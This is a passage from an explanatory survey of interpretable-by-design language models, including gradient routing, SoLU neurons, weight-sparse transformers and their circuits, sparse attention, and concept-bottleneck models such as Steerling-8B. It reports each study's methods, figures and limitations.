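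*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) shows that even these scores overstate performance, because they count individual tokens and a single wrong token makes an answer wrong. With the standard training setup, its best model for frequency ranking got 82.89% of tokens right but only 16.45% of complete answers. On addition, the figures were 75.12% and 2.73%. After changes that included new training examples, the best models got 57.60% of complete answers right on frequency ranking and 76.30% on addition. Sharpening the blends can also make a good model much less accurate. Partway through training, one addition model got 90.50% of complete answers right, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.16% right.

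Readable code helps researchers find and fix mistakes. One program, which counts how often each number occurs, was right on every test example, but a verifier found that it answered "six" for a list of seven 4s. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly, but that "seven" was missing from its list of possible answers because it had never appeared in training. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, which then answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly.

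But a program that can be traced can still be hard to understand. The frequency-ranking program has 96 learned components and more than 2,000 lines of code. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it answered 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the mistake to a step that correctly counted four 4s. The count then lowered the score of "3" by 8.584 and that of "4" by only 1.445, which put "4" ahead for second place. They could explain this wrong answer completely, but they could not work out the program's general method for ranking.

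### Gradient routing

Some designs make it possible to know where a capability is without showing how it works. Training normally lets every passage adjust every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restrict which parts of the network a given passage can change. They replace a part's activation a with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks gradients. The two terms always add up to a, so the network's output is unaffected. In the backward pass, only a share m of the gradient gets through. Setting m to 0 for some passages prevents them from training the weights behind that activation.

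In a simple demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuild them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half, and added a penalty that favoured small values. A separate decoder that was given only the second half could rebuild 5 to 9, but produced almost the same blur for every picture of a digit from 0 to 4.

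In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the prediction of the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. Adding a number to that dimension made the model write about California. The tokens most closely aligned with the dimension afterwards also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although only "California" had been routed there. They call this spread to related material "absorption", and it matters because labels are rarely complete.

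They used absorption to remove a capability from a model of 28 million parameters that wrote children's stories:

1. They added extra neurons to some layers.
2. During training, they routed selected tokens in stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland to the extra neurons.
3. They deleted those neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

When only some of the forest stories had labels, the method worked better than every alternative tested, including training a new model without the labelled stories. It also worked in a 700-million-parameter model. A later technique, selective gradient masking, likewise trains a capability into a chosen part of the network.

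The main drawback is the labelling. A keyword search was enough to find passages about forests, but it would be harder to label every passage that could teach a model to deceive. The extra neurons also add computation during training, but they are then removed, so the finished model is no slower. The chosen region remains opaque. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to delete it, but a researcher could not use gradient routing to learn how the model wrote about forests.

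### Readable neurons and hidden features

The hardest case to judge is the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic designed to discourage polysemantic neurons. It replaces the usual nonlinear function in an MLP block with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns the neurons' inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger inputs. Strongly active neurons therefore suppress weaker ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A concept that uses a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), stays about the same, but one spread over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

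With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then followed SoLU with LayerNorm, which rescales the activations to a standard size. This recovered almost all of the lost performance. In models of up to about 50 billion parameters, the combination had the same effect on performance as making the model at most 5% larger or smaller, and it slowed training by less than 1%.

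To test readability, members of the team looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They marked the neuron as interpretable if, after a minute or two, one idea seemed to explain at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from each model, the 64-layer increase amounts to about five neurons, which could easily be chance.

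The trouble is that the normalisation step may have restored performance by letting the hidden concepts back in. If SoLU shrinks a concept that is spread over many neurons, rescaling can enlarge it again before the next layer reads it. The formula makes the problem plain. Softmax divides every neuron's value by the same number, and normalisation cancels any such common factor, so

LayerNorm(x × softmax(x)) = LayerNorm(x × exp(x))

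The division therefore changes the activations that researchers inspect but has no effect on what the rest of the model receives.

Elhage and colleagues found some evidence that this happened. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. A team member sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted that description. After normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the difference was large. Someone looking only at the activations before normalisation could wrongly conclude that they had seen every feature.

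Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand neurons in the first MLP layer, where they had previously made almost no progress. They later became more pessimistic about their test, which covers only strong activations. They found that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active may well have others when weakly active. A design that encourages neurons to appear to have a single meaning when strongly active can therefore score well without making the model much easier to trace.

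### The case for a necessary trade-off

One argument that transparency must cost performance starts from the range of models that training can choose from:

1. A design that forces computation into a traceable form rules out some of the models that an unconstrained network of the same size could become.
2. The best model in a smaller class cannot beat the best model in a larger class that contains it.
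3. For difficult tasks such as predicting text, some of the excluded models are better than all those that remain.
4. Training finds a model close to the best in either class.
5. The traceable model will therefore perform worse.

Step 2 is a mathematical fact. If T is the class of traceable models, U is the larger class and L is the loss, then

min L over U ≤ min L over T

But the two sides can be equal, so the conclusion depends on step 3. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, state a version of step 3 for models that predict from a list of concepts. Let Z be the input, C the concepts computed from it, Y the right answer and Ŷ the model's prediction. Then

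I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, if a model may describe fruit only as round and small, it loses whatever the texture would have revealed, and no amount of training can recover it.

Step 4 is weaker than it looks, because the size of the model class does not always determine how well a trained model performs. A Transformer Program beat an ordinary transformer at finding names of people and places in news articles, scoring 76.1 against 70.5. There were only about 14,000 training sentences, and with so little data a constraint may keep a model from learning accidental patterns. In another case, training did worse than the constraints required, because they allowed a perfect program but gradient descent did not find it.

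Another argument that transparency must reduce performance is based on capacity. If superposition lets a network store more useful concepts than it has neurons, a model that gives each concept its own neuron must leave some out, so it will predict worse than an ordinary model of the same size. As expected from this argument, SoLU's performance dropped when its design suppressed overlapping concepts, and recovered with a step that could let them back in.

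Elhage and colleagues called this evidence circumstantial. They had added the normalisation step hoping it would make training easier, and it may have helped partly for that reason. The premise that neurons must share concepts is also in dispute, since Arora and colleagues found that ordinary neurons can give circuits as small as those made of autoencoder features, and Cammarata found that ordinary architectural improvements made an image model's neurons much easier to read. Even if the premise is right, it only shows that a transparent model would perform worse than an ordinary one of the same size. A developer could add neurons until every concept had its own, which would take extra compute instead of lowering capability.

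### Many good models, or an opaque remainder

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gave the best-known reply to the first argument. She argued that many models usually reach nearly the same accuracy on a task, and that if there are enough of them, some will probably be readable. Step 3 of the argument above may then be true but unimportant, because the best excluded model is only slightly better than the best readable one.

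Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tabular data, where each column already has a meaning, such as a person's age or number of previous convictions, so a readable model only has to combine the columns simply. Text has no such columns, and a language model has to build concepts from tokens before it can combine them. Barbiero and colleagues similarly argue that linear models and decision trees are readable only if their inputs are concepts that people understand. For language, Elhage and colleagues trained two networks that performed equally well, and the one using SoLU had many more readable neurons. But if its remaining features are hidden, it is not a readable model that performs just as well.

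Barbiero and colleagues go further and call the trade-off "an artefact of model design". Their solution is to let a second, opaque component supply whatever the readable one misses:

f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z)

F predicts from the concepts c, and the residual r can use anything in the input. To stop r from taking over the prediction, F is trained on its own errors, and no gradients flow back to it from r. Switching r off therefore leaves exactly the model that F would have become if trained alone. Training also encourages r to stay the same when someone changes a concept, so that the change has the same effect on the full prediction as on F's. The first argument does not apply to the full model f because, unlike F, it is not restricted to a smaller class.

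They tested the idea on four-layer language models trained on simple stories, with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens and 623 concepts. Their model had 6.02 million parameters, 43% more than the ordinary model's 4.21 million and about a twentieth as many as GPT-2 small. According to the abstract, such models match the performance of opaque ones, but in the results, adding a residual only closed most of the gap in perplexity. A model that used concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of the ordinary model, and the new model did about as badly with its residual switched off.

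A large enough residual can always close the performance gap, since r could be an ordinary language model with F's prediction subtracted. Full performance and a readable component can therefore coexist, as the theory claims, but there is still a trade-off in how much the readable component contributes to the predictions. A tenfold difference in perplexity is a difference in loss of about 2.3, so in these tests most of the model's ability to predict text came from the opaque component.

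## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each MLP neuron reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one of the numbers in the residual stream vector). In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed most of these connections during training, producing small language models in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They expected the resulting circuits to be smaller and easier to read, because a neuron with only a few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many channels.

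### How the training works

The models resemble GPT-2, usually with eight layers, and learned from Python code that larger OpenAI models had written. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take an ordinary training step, which can change any weight.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the weights furthest from zero and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same share of its weights.
3. Lower that share slightly. It starts at 100% and usually reaches its target halfway through training.

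Suppose a matrix has four weights, 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0, and only two may be nonzero. If a training step changes them to 0.9, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, the method keeps 0.9 and 0.4 and sets the others to zero. A weight that was zero can therefore become nonzero, which lets the model change its connections as it learns.

The rule also applies to the token embeddings. A milder rule keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network. Gao and colleagues added one dense component, a table of scores for which token tends to follow which. The table is easy to interpret, and it stores common pairs so the sparse weights don't need to.

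Training became unstable without a limit on the size of each gradient, and the learning rate had to rise as the number of nonzero weights fell. Many neurons also stopped responding to any input, even though most of them had to keep at least four nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues list instability and difficulty of scaling as the main limitations of the approach.

### Measuring the circuits

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a Python snippet. In one task, it must close a string with the right quotation mark. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

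The parts of these circuits are far smaller than attention heads. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of a head's query, key or value, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a single nonzero weight. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel counts as three nodes and two edges.

To find a circuit, the team learned a mask that switches each node on or off, with a penalty for every node left on. They froze the removed nodes at their average activation over the pretraining text. They looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A model's overall score is the geometric mean of its circuits' edge counts.

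The researchers chose mean ablation over patching between paired prompts because both prompts in a set-or-string pair use the same variable name, so patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

By this measure, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar pretraining loss. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

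### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Given the start of a call such as `print("hello`, it chooses the closing quotation mark as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening token. One is positive for both `("` and `('`, so it detects any quotation mark. The other is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so it distinguishes the two types.
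2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key. The query at the last token is roughly constant, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark and ignores the words after it.
3. The head uses the other neuron's signal as its value. It copies a positive number for a double quotation mark and a negative number for a single one.
4. That number raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

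To check that the head doesn't rely on changes in the query, Gao and colleagues fixed the query at one value across all the pretraining text, which raised the loss by only 0.000026. They also found that, in ordinary code, one of the head's output channels is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. They chose that channel as a good example, and some other nodes have less consistent meanings.

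### Counting brackets, and how to fool the model

Another task is to close a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges:

1. The embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels. An attention head adds these together in one value channel, which detects open brackets.
2. The head attends almost equally to every token, so its output is the average of the detector over the text so far. A residual channel stores this average as the list's depth.
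3. A second head uses the depth as its query. This head has an attention sink, a constant that absorbs attention unless a token scores high enough. The head therefore responds only when the depth is large, and then promotes `]]`.

Because the model takes an average, its output should depend on the length of the text and on any stray brackets before the list. The invented numbers below illustrate why, assuming the model outputs `]]` when the average exceeds 0.15.

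| Input | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with unmatched brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |

Both predicted mistakes occurred. A code comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with `]]`, and long nested lists made the unpruned model answer `]`. These failures are the study's best evidence that its explanations are right, because the predictions held on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. They may rely on an average too, although they could fail for other reasons.

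A third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token that sets its type. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that token and copies the type. This resembles the two steps of an induction head.

### The trade-off between capability and circuit size

When the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues could reduce both circuit size and loss by making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights. In a wider model, those weights have more places to go, and each neuron has fewer of them.

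The extra width takes a lot of compute even though it consists of zeros, so this does not mean that transparency takes less compute as models grow. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The version published at ICML 2026 still describes it as a challenge to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run.

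#### Why sparse weights waste hardware

AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its Tensor Cores, the units designed for this, and about 60 trillion in its other units. A Tensor Core operation can cover a block of 128 by 256 numbers. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, such a block contains about 33 useful weights out of 32,768.

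The chip can either multiply by all the zeros or use its slower units, which can skip them. Gao and colleagues found the slower units more efficient when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. Their training procedure can't yet take advantage of this, partly because it starts with a dense model. It also needs a gradient for every weight, including the zeros, to choose which weights to keep, and the optimiser stores running averages for all of them.

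Better software and better ways to revive dead neurons could reduce the compute that sparse models need. But Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip built for sparse models could not be as efficient as one built for dense models. It would need wiring to connect any input to any output, which would take up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic.

They therefore consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way. In a post with the same title as the paper, Leo Gao (leogao, 2025) says the main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size. Even one about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, could help researchers develop a general theory of cognition. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says researchers could get around the inefficiency by finding training methods that need less compute or by extracting sparse circuits from existing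 dense models.

### Bridges to an existing dense model

For the second route, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense one and connected them with bridges. A bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back. There is one before every attention and MLP block. Besides predicting text, training has to meet two requirements:

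- Each translation must be close to the other model's real activations.
- A hybrid that starts in one model and finishes in the other must predict the same tokens as the dense model.

If this works, changing an interpretable node in the sparse model should translate into a meaningful change in the dense model. The team tested this twice with four-layer models. Each time, they picked an important node from a sparse circuit, calculated how its activation would differ on the opposite prompt, and added the translated difference to the dense model's activations.

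In the first test, they changed a node for the type of quotation mark from double to single. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they took code ending in `return True` and changed a node that indicates whether the line should end in a colon, as it should after `while True`. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

The tests suggest that the dense model reads the same information along the translated directions, but they don't show that it computes that information with the same circuit. Gao and colleagues chose the nodes by hand and call the results preliminary. They suggest using bridges to study narrow but important behaviours in larger models, such as deception, because explaining a frontier model's behaviour on all text would take too many resources.

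### How much of the model a person can read

A circuit diagram omits most of the connections of the parts it shows. Gao and colleagues counted how many edges link those parts to the rest of the network:

| Circuit | Parts described | Edges to the rest of the network | Could one trace it without examples of the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Probably |
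| Type of a variable | 7 attention channels | 100 | Perhaps not |
| Brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the diagram | Probably not |

The last column gives the team's own judgement. It matters because someone who could read circuits directly from the weights might find behaviours that nobody had thought to test. For now, this seems realistic only for the quotation-mark circuit. In harder tasks, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though less than in dense models.

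The diagrams also took manual work. The team picked three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each, partly removing nodes that the automatic search had left in. For the bracket circuit, they also deleted an attention layer that seemed only to amplify an earlier signal, and scaled up that signal to compensate. To check this, they replaced the layer's contribution with a linear function of the earlier signal. This raised the loss by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, so the layer was mostly but not entirely redundant. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition if researchers use it freely.

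Circuit size is only a proxy for how well people can understand a circuit. A small circuit may still contain a node whose exact value matters, such as the one for list depth, and explaining when that node is active does not explain its value. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to turn every node into an on-off switch. They often succeeded, but the results were noisy. Models with more nonzero weights generally did better but have larger circuits, so the two measures of interpretability favour different models.

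The team also says that its circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. Replacing supposedly irrelevant nodes with their values on random text is only part of that test, yet it hurt the circuits' performance much more than mean ablation did.

### Small circuits that the model does not use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than dense ones on two pronoun-choice tasks. On a third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

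But Drori found four signs that the pruned circuits did not match what the model was doing:

- **A nonsense task.** Drori searched for a circuit that answers "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which the model had no reason to learn. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The normal pronoun task needed about 10.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, and works only because the remaining value channels barely respond to anything except names.
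- **Changed roles.** One node is negative for female names in the pruned circuit but positive for male names in the full model.
- **Different generalisation.** One task used sentences of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged ...", where the answer is "him". The search used only pairs of names with different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Many circuits did this, and almost always failed when both names had the same gender. The full model still got 81% of those sentences right.

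The search can find such circuits because it optimises the result, not the match with the original computation. Normalisation can help a circuit get a good result without that match because, as in self-repair, it enlarges whatever remains after an ablation. A few nodes can then have much more influence than they had in the full model. When Drori froze the normalisation at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another.

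Drori's results are a reason to distrust the pruning, but not necessarily the sparse training. They apply less directly to the OpenAI circuits because Drori replaced removed nodes with zeros instead of averages. Zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The bracket circuit has independent support because it predicted mistakes by the unpruned model. The comparison of circuit sizes has no such support, and Drori recommends repeating it with a more faithful pruning method. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition proposed testing circuits with random or adversarial ablations, as VPD does with pieces of weights.

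### Describing individual weights

Another way to avoid the problems with pruning is to study the weights directly, without choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to state when each weight matters across the whole training distribution:

1. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most.
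2. They gave a language model those passages and asked for short rules, written as Python functions, that say where the weight matters.
3. They removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and measured how much of the lost performance returned.
4. They did the reverse, keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Keeping the weight only where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.0001 above normal, so the rule recovers 0.9 of the effect. Keeping it only where the rule doesn't apply recovers 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half the text. The limit on text is needed because a rule that applied everywhere would recover the full effect without explaining anything.

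The researchers tested samples of nonzero MLP weights from four models. In the strictest test, a rule had to score reliably well on ten new sets of text.

| Model | Same text used to write the rule | One new set of text | Ten new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

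Drori's two models allow the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training data. The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the more favourable figures of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These figures match the test on one new set of text.

One weight in the OpenAI model matters at the words `import` and `from`. A neuron in the same model responds to numbers, and some of its nine input weights are for one-digit numbers while others are for two or three digits. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the strictest test.

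Most nonzero weights still failed the test. Some of them may have a clear role that a rule about nearby tokens can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person. The percentages also vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes, so thousands of such rules would not explain a behaviour.

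### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Other researchers have tried to get small circuits without training a weight-sparse model from scratch. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start with a finished model and remove connections between tokens. They give each attention head a gate for every pair of positions, which is open with probability

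σ(q · k)

where q and k are the query and key, and σ is the same squeezing function as in the learned masks. A closed gate blocks all information between the two positions. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the loss. If the loss goes over the limit, the pressure to close gates falls automatically.

In GPT-2, 0.22% of the attention connections remained, and the target loss was 3.50, compared with 3.48 originally. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% remained, and the target loss was 2.29, compared with 2.25. So on most tokens, a typical head attends to no tokens. Circuits that explained 90% of the model's preference for the right answer had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. For copying a sequence of letters, the GPT-2 circuit had 9 heads instead of 61.

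Sparse attention also helps with attribution graphs, which normally do not show why heads attend where they do. In the sparse GPT-2, 16 times fewer pairs of positions, on average, accounted for 90% of each connection between features, and analysing a graph took minutes instead of hours. Draye and colleagues' largest model is also by far the largest made sparse in the studies described here, with almost no increase in loss. But the MLP blocks stay dense, so a traced path shows where information went but not what the model did with it there. The training texts were also short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo.

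In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix W of an existing model as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. These units become the parts of a circuit.

They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and briefly retrained the nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained from scratch using the OpenAI approach with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion that training from scratch required. The circuits were of similar quality on two tasks. On the Mary and John task and Python documentation, removing the circuit harmed the decomposed model but barely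 harmed the model trained from scratch.

The saving is impressive, but only about 68% of the weights in this comparison were zero, far below the 99.9% in the sparsest OpenAI models. The comparison doesn't show that decomposition can produce circuits as simple as the one for quotation marks.

The third alternative limits activity instead of connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire on any token. Given a description of a neuron, a language model predicted with 87% accuracy which passages activated it, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. They also looked for circuits behind 15 single predictions. In 14 cases, 50 neurons or fewer recovered at least 95% of the probability of the right word, and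 the median circuit had 12 neurons.

This model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense model with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions and found that the loss is roughly

1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M sets the width of the MLP blocks and K is the number of neurons that can fire. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires MLP blocks about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. They think that large models could afford this, because mixture-of-experts models already have very wide MLP layers. The formula comes from tiny models that write simple stories, and nobody has tested it on a large one.

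## Language models that pass their output through named concepts

Weight-sparse training leaves a model with fewer connections, but people still have to work out what its parts mean. With a concept bottleneck, designers first choose a list of concepts, then train the model to predict from them.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

The standard version, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a classifier made of two functions. The first gives the input x a score for each concept, and the second predicts the answer y from those scores alone:

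x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c)

For example, a bird classifier might score a photograph for "yellow breast", "hooked beak" and "webbed feet", and then use those scores to choose a species. If ψ is linear, its output is a weighted sum of the concept scores, so we can calculate how much each concept contributed. Every training example must be labelled with the right concepts as well as the right answer. Training uses a concept loss, which penalises wrong concept scores, and a prediction loss, which penalises wrong answers.

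A concept bottleneck loses accuracy when its list omits something relevant, but the model can recover some of that accuracy through leakage, where a concept's score carries information beyond the concept it names. Suppose two species both have yellow breasts and match on every other concept in the list. If the two losses train the whole model together, it may learn to score one species 0.95 for "yellow breast" and the other 0.85. Both scores correctly mean "yes", but ψ can use the difference to distinguish the species. The weighted sum is still correct, but anyone who reads it will misunderstand why the model chose that species.

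Koh and colleagues could avoid this by training ψ on the true concepts instead of the predicted scores, so that it never learned to use such small differences. But ψ is then not trained on the imperfect scores it will receive in use. Later designs added a side channel for whatever the concepts leave out, like the residual in Barbiero and colleagues' models.

CB-LLM, a language model design from 2025, has a side channel of this kind, and its training is meant to remove information about the concepts from that channel. Its concept lists were short and specific to a task, such as world, sport, business and technology for news articles. A model that writes about any subject would need a far longer list. Codebook Features, from 2024, needs no labels because it rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a list that the model learns. According to Gao and colleagues, it was tested only on fairly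 small models and a limited set of tasks.

### A list of 33,732 concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe such a model. Steerling-8B, made by the company Guide Labs, has about 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. Labelling its training text by hand was out of the question, so they built the list by machine:

1. A language model with 24 billion parameters, made by Mistral, read 44 million short passages and wrote about 500 million tags for them.
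2. An algorithm grouped similar tags. The Mistral model rated how coherent the groups were and named those that passed, and further steps merged near-duplicates. With about 130 labels for tone, demographic references and alignment, the list came to 33,732.
3. A smaller model learned to assign these labels and applied them to the training text, about 11 billion passages.

To check whether the concepts made sense to people, Madsen and colleagues showed nine annotators the words most typical of 100 concepts, without the names. The annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the machine-generated names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50, so the machine-generated names seem to describe the word lists well.

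The labels' fit to individual passages is less clear. On new text, the smaller model's labels averaged 2.94 for relevance, on a scale where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 "moderately present". The same Mistral model that had written the original tags gave these ratings, though people who rated small samples from earlier steps gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the model did.

### Splitting a score into three

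Steerling is a diffusion language model, which means that it doesn't write strictly from left to right. It starts with a block of 64 blank tokens and fills in whichever blank it is most confident about. Otherwise, most of it is an ordinary transformer. The concept module comes after the last layer and splits the final residual stream h at each position into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

- **Known concepts (k̂):** each named concept has a direction, which the module multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. It then adds up the results.
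- **Unknown concepts (û):** the module does the same for 101,196 concepts that have no labels in training.
- **Residual (ε):** this is whatever the known and unknown concepts fail to account for.

The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some unknown concepts that turned out to be meaningful, such as British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. But people have to interpret the unknown concepts after training, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

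The final matrix is linear, so each token's logit also splits into three parts. In this invented example, h is the two-dimensional vector (3, 2). The model is completing "The court ruled that the contract was", and the final matrix's vector for the token "void" is (2, 1).

| Part | Activation × direction | Result | Contribution to "void" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: "contract law" | 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
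| Known: "formal tone" | 0.5 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| One unknown concept | 0.8 × (1, 1) | (0.8, 0.8) | 2.4 |
| Residual | the rest of h | (0.4, 0.7) | 1.5 |
| Total | | (3, 2) | 8.0 |

Each contribution is a dot product with (2, 1), and they sum to exactly the logit of 8.0. But the split would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. If the activation of "contract law" were 0, the residual would become (2.2, 0.7) and contribute 5.1, and the total would still be 8.0. Whether the split is informative depends on how training shaped the concepts.

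Madsen and colleagues trained the model with four losses. The first is the usual loss for predicting text. The second is the concept loss, which uses the probability that a concept appears at least once in a passage, because the labels apply to whole passages and not to tokens. If a concept's activations on two tokens are 0.5 and 0.2, this probability is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6. The third loss trains the unknown concepts to reconstruct what the correct known concepts leave out, and the fourth penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts. The last two losses adjust only the component that computes the unknown concepts, which makes it resemble a sparse autoencoder trained alongside the model. Training also switches the residual off at random, so that the model relies on it less.

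### Leakage in a language model

To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels during training. They tested this on models with 1.5 billion parameters. In one run they replaced the predictions half the time throughout training, and in another they gradually stopped replacing them.

The two models were equally good at language, but the second model's concepts matched their names less well. A judge model compared each concept's name with the tokens that the concept's direction promotes most. It scored the first model about 3.7 out of 5 and the second, which had to rely on its own concept predictions, about 2.6.

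That is what leakage would produce, but the evidence is indirect. The judge evaluated the concepts' directions, not the information in their activations. A direction could promote all the right words for "sports" while its activation also encoded someone's gender. The penalty on correlation would not prevent this, because it compares the known part with the unknown part and detects only linear relationships.

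### What passes through the concepts

Madsen and colleagues report that about 88% of the logit magnitude comes from the concept module. For each predicted token, they calculate

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

In the example, the named concepts contribute 4.1 of the 8.0 total and the unknown ones 2.4, so the figure is 81%, although the named concepts supply only 51%. It would still be 81% if the named concepts contributed 0.1 and the unknown ones 6.4. Madsen and colleagues do not give the share of the named concepts alone. In one of their experiments, giving the unknown concepts a larger matrix raised the figure from about 80% to 90% without changing the match between names and directions. So the 88% figure does not measure how much of the output people can read.

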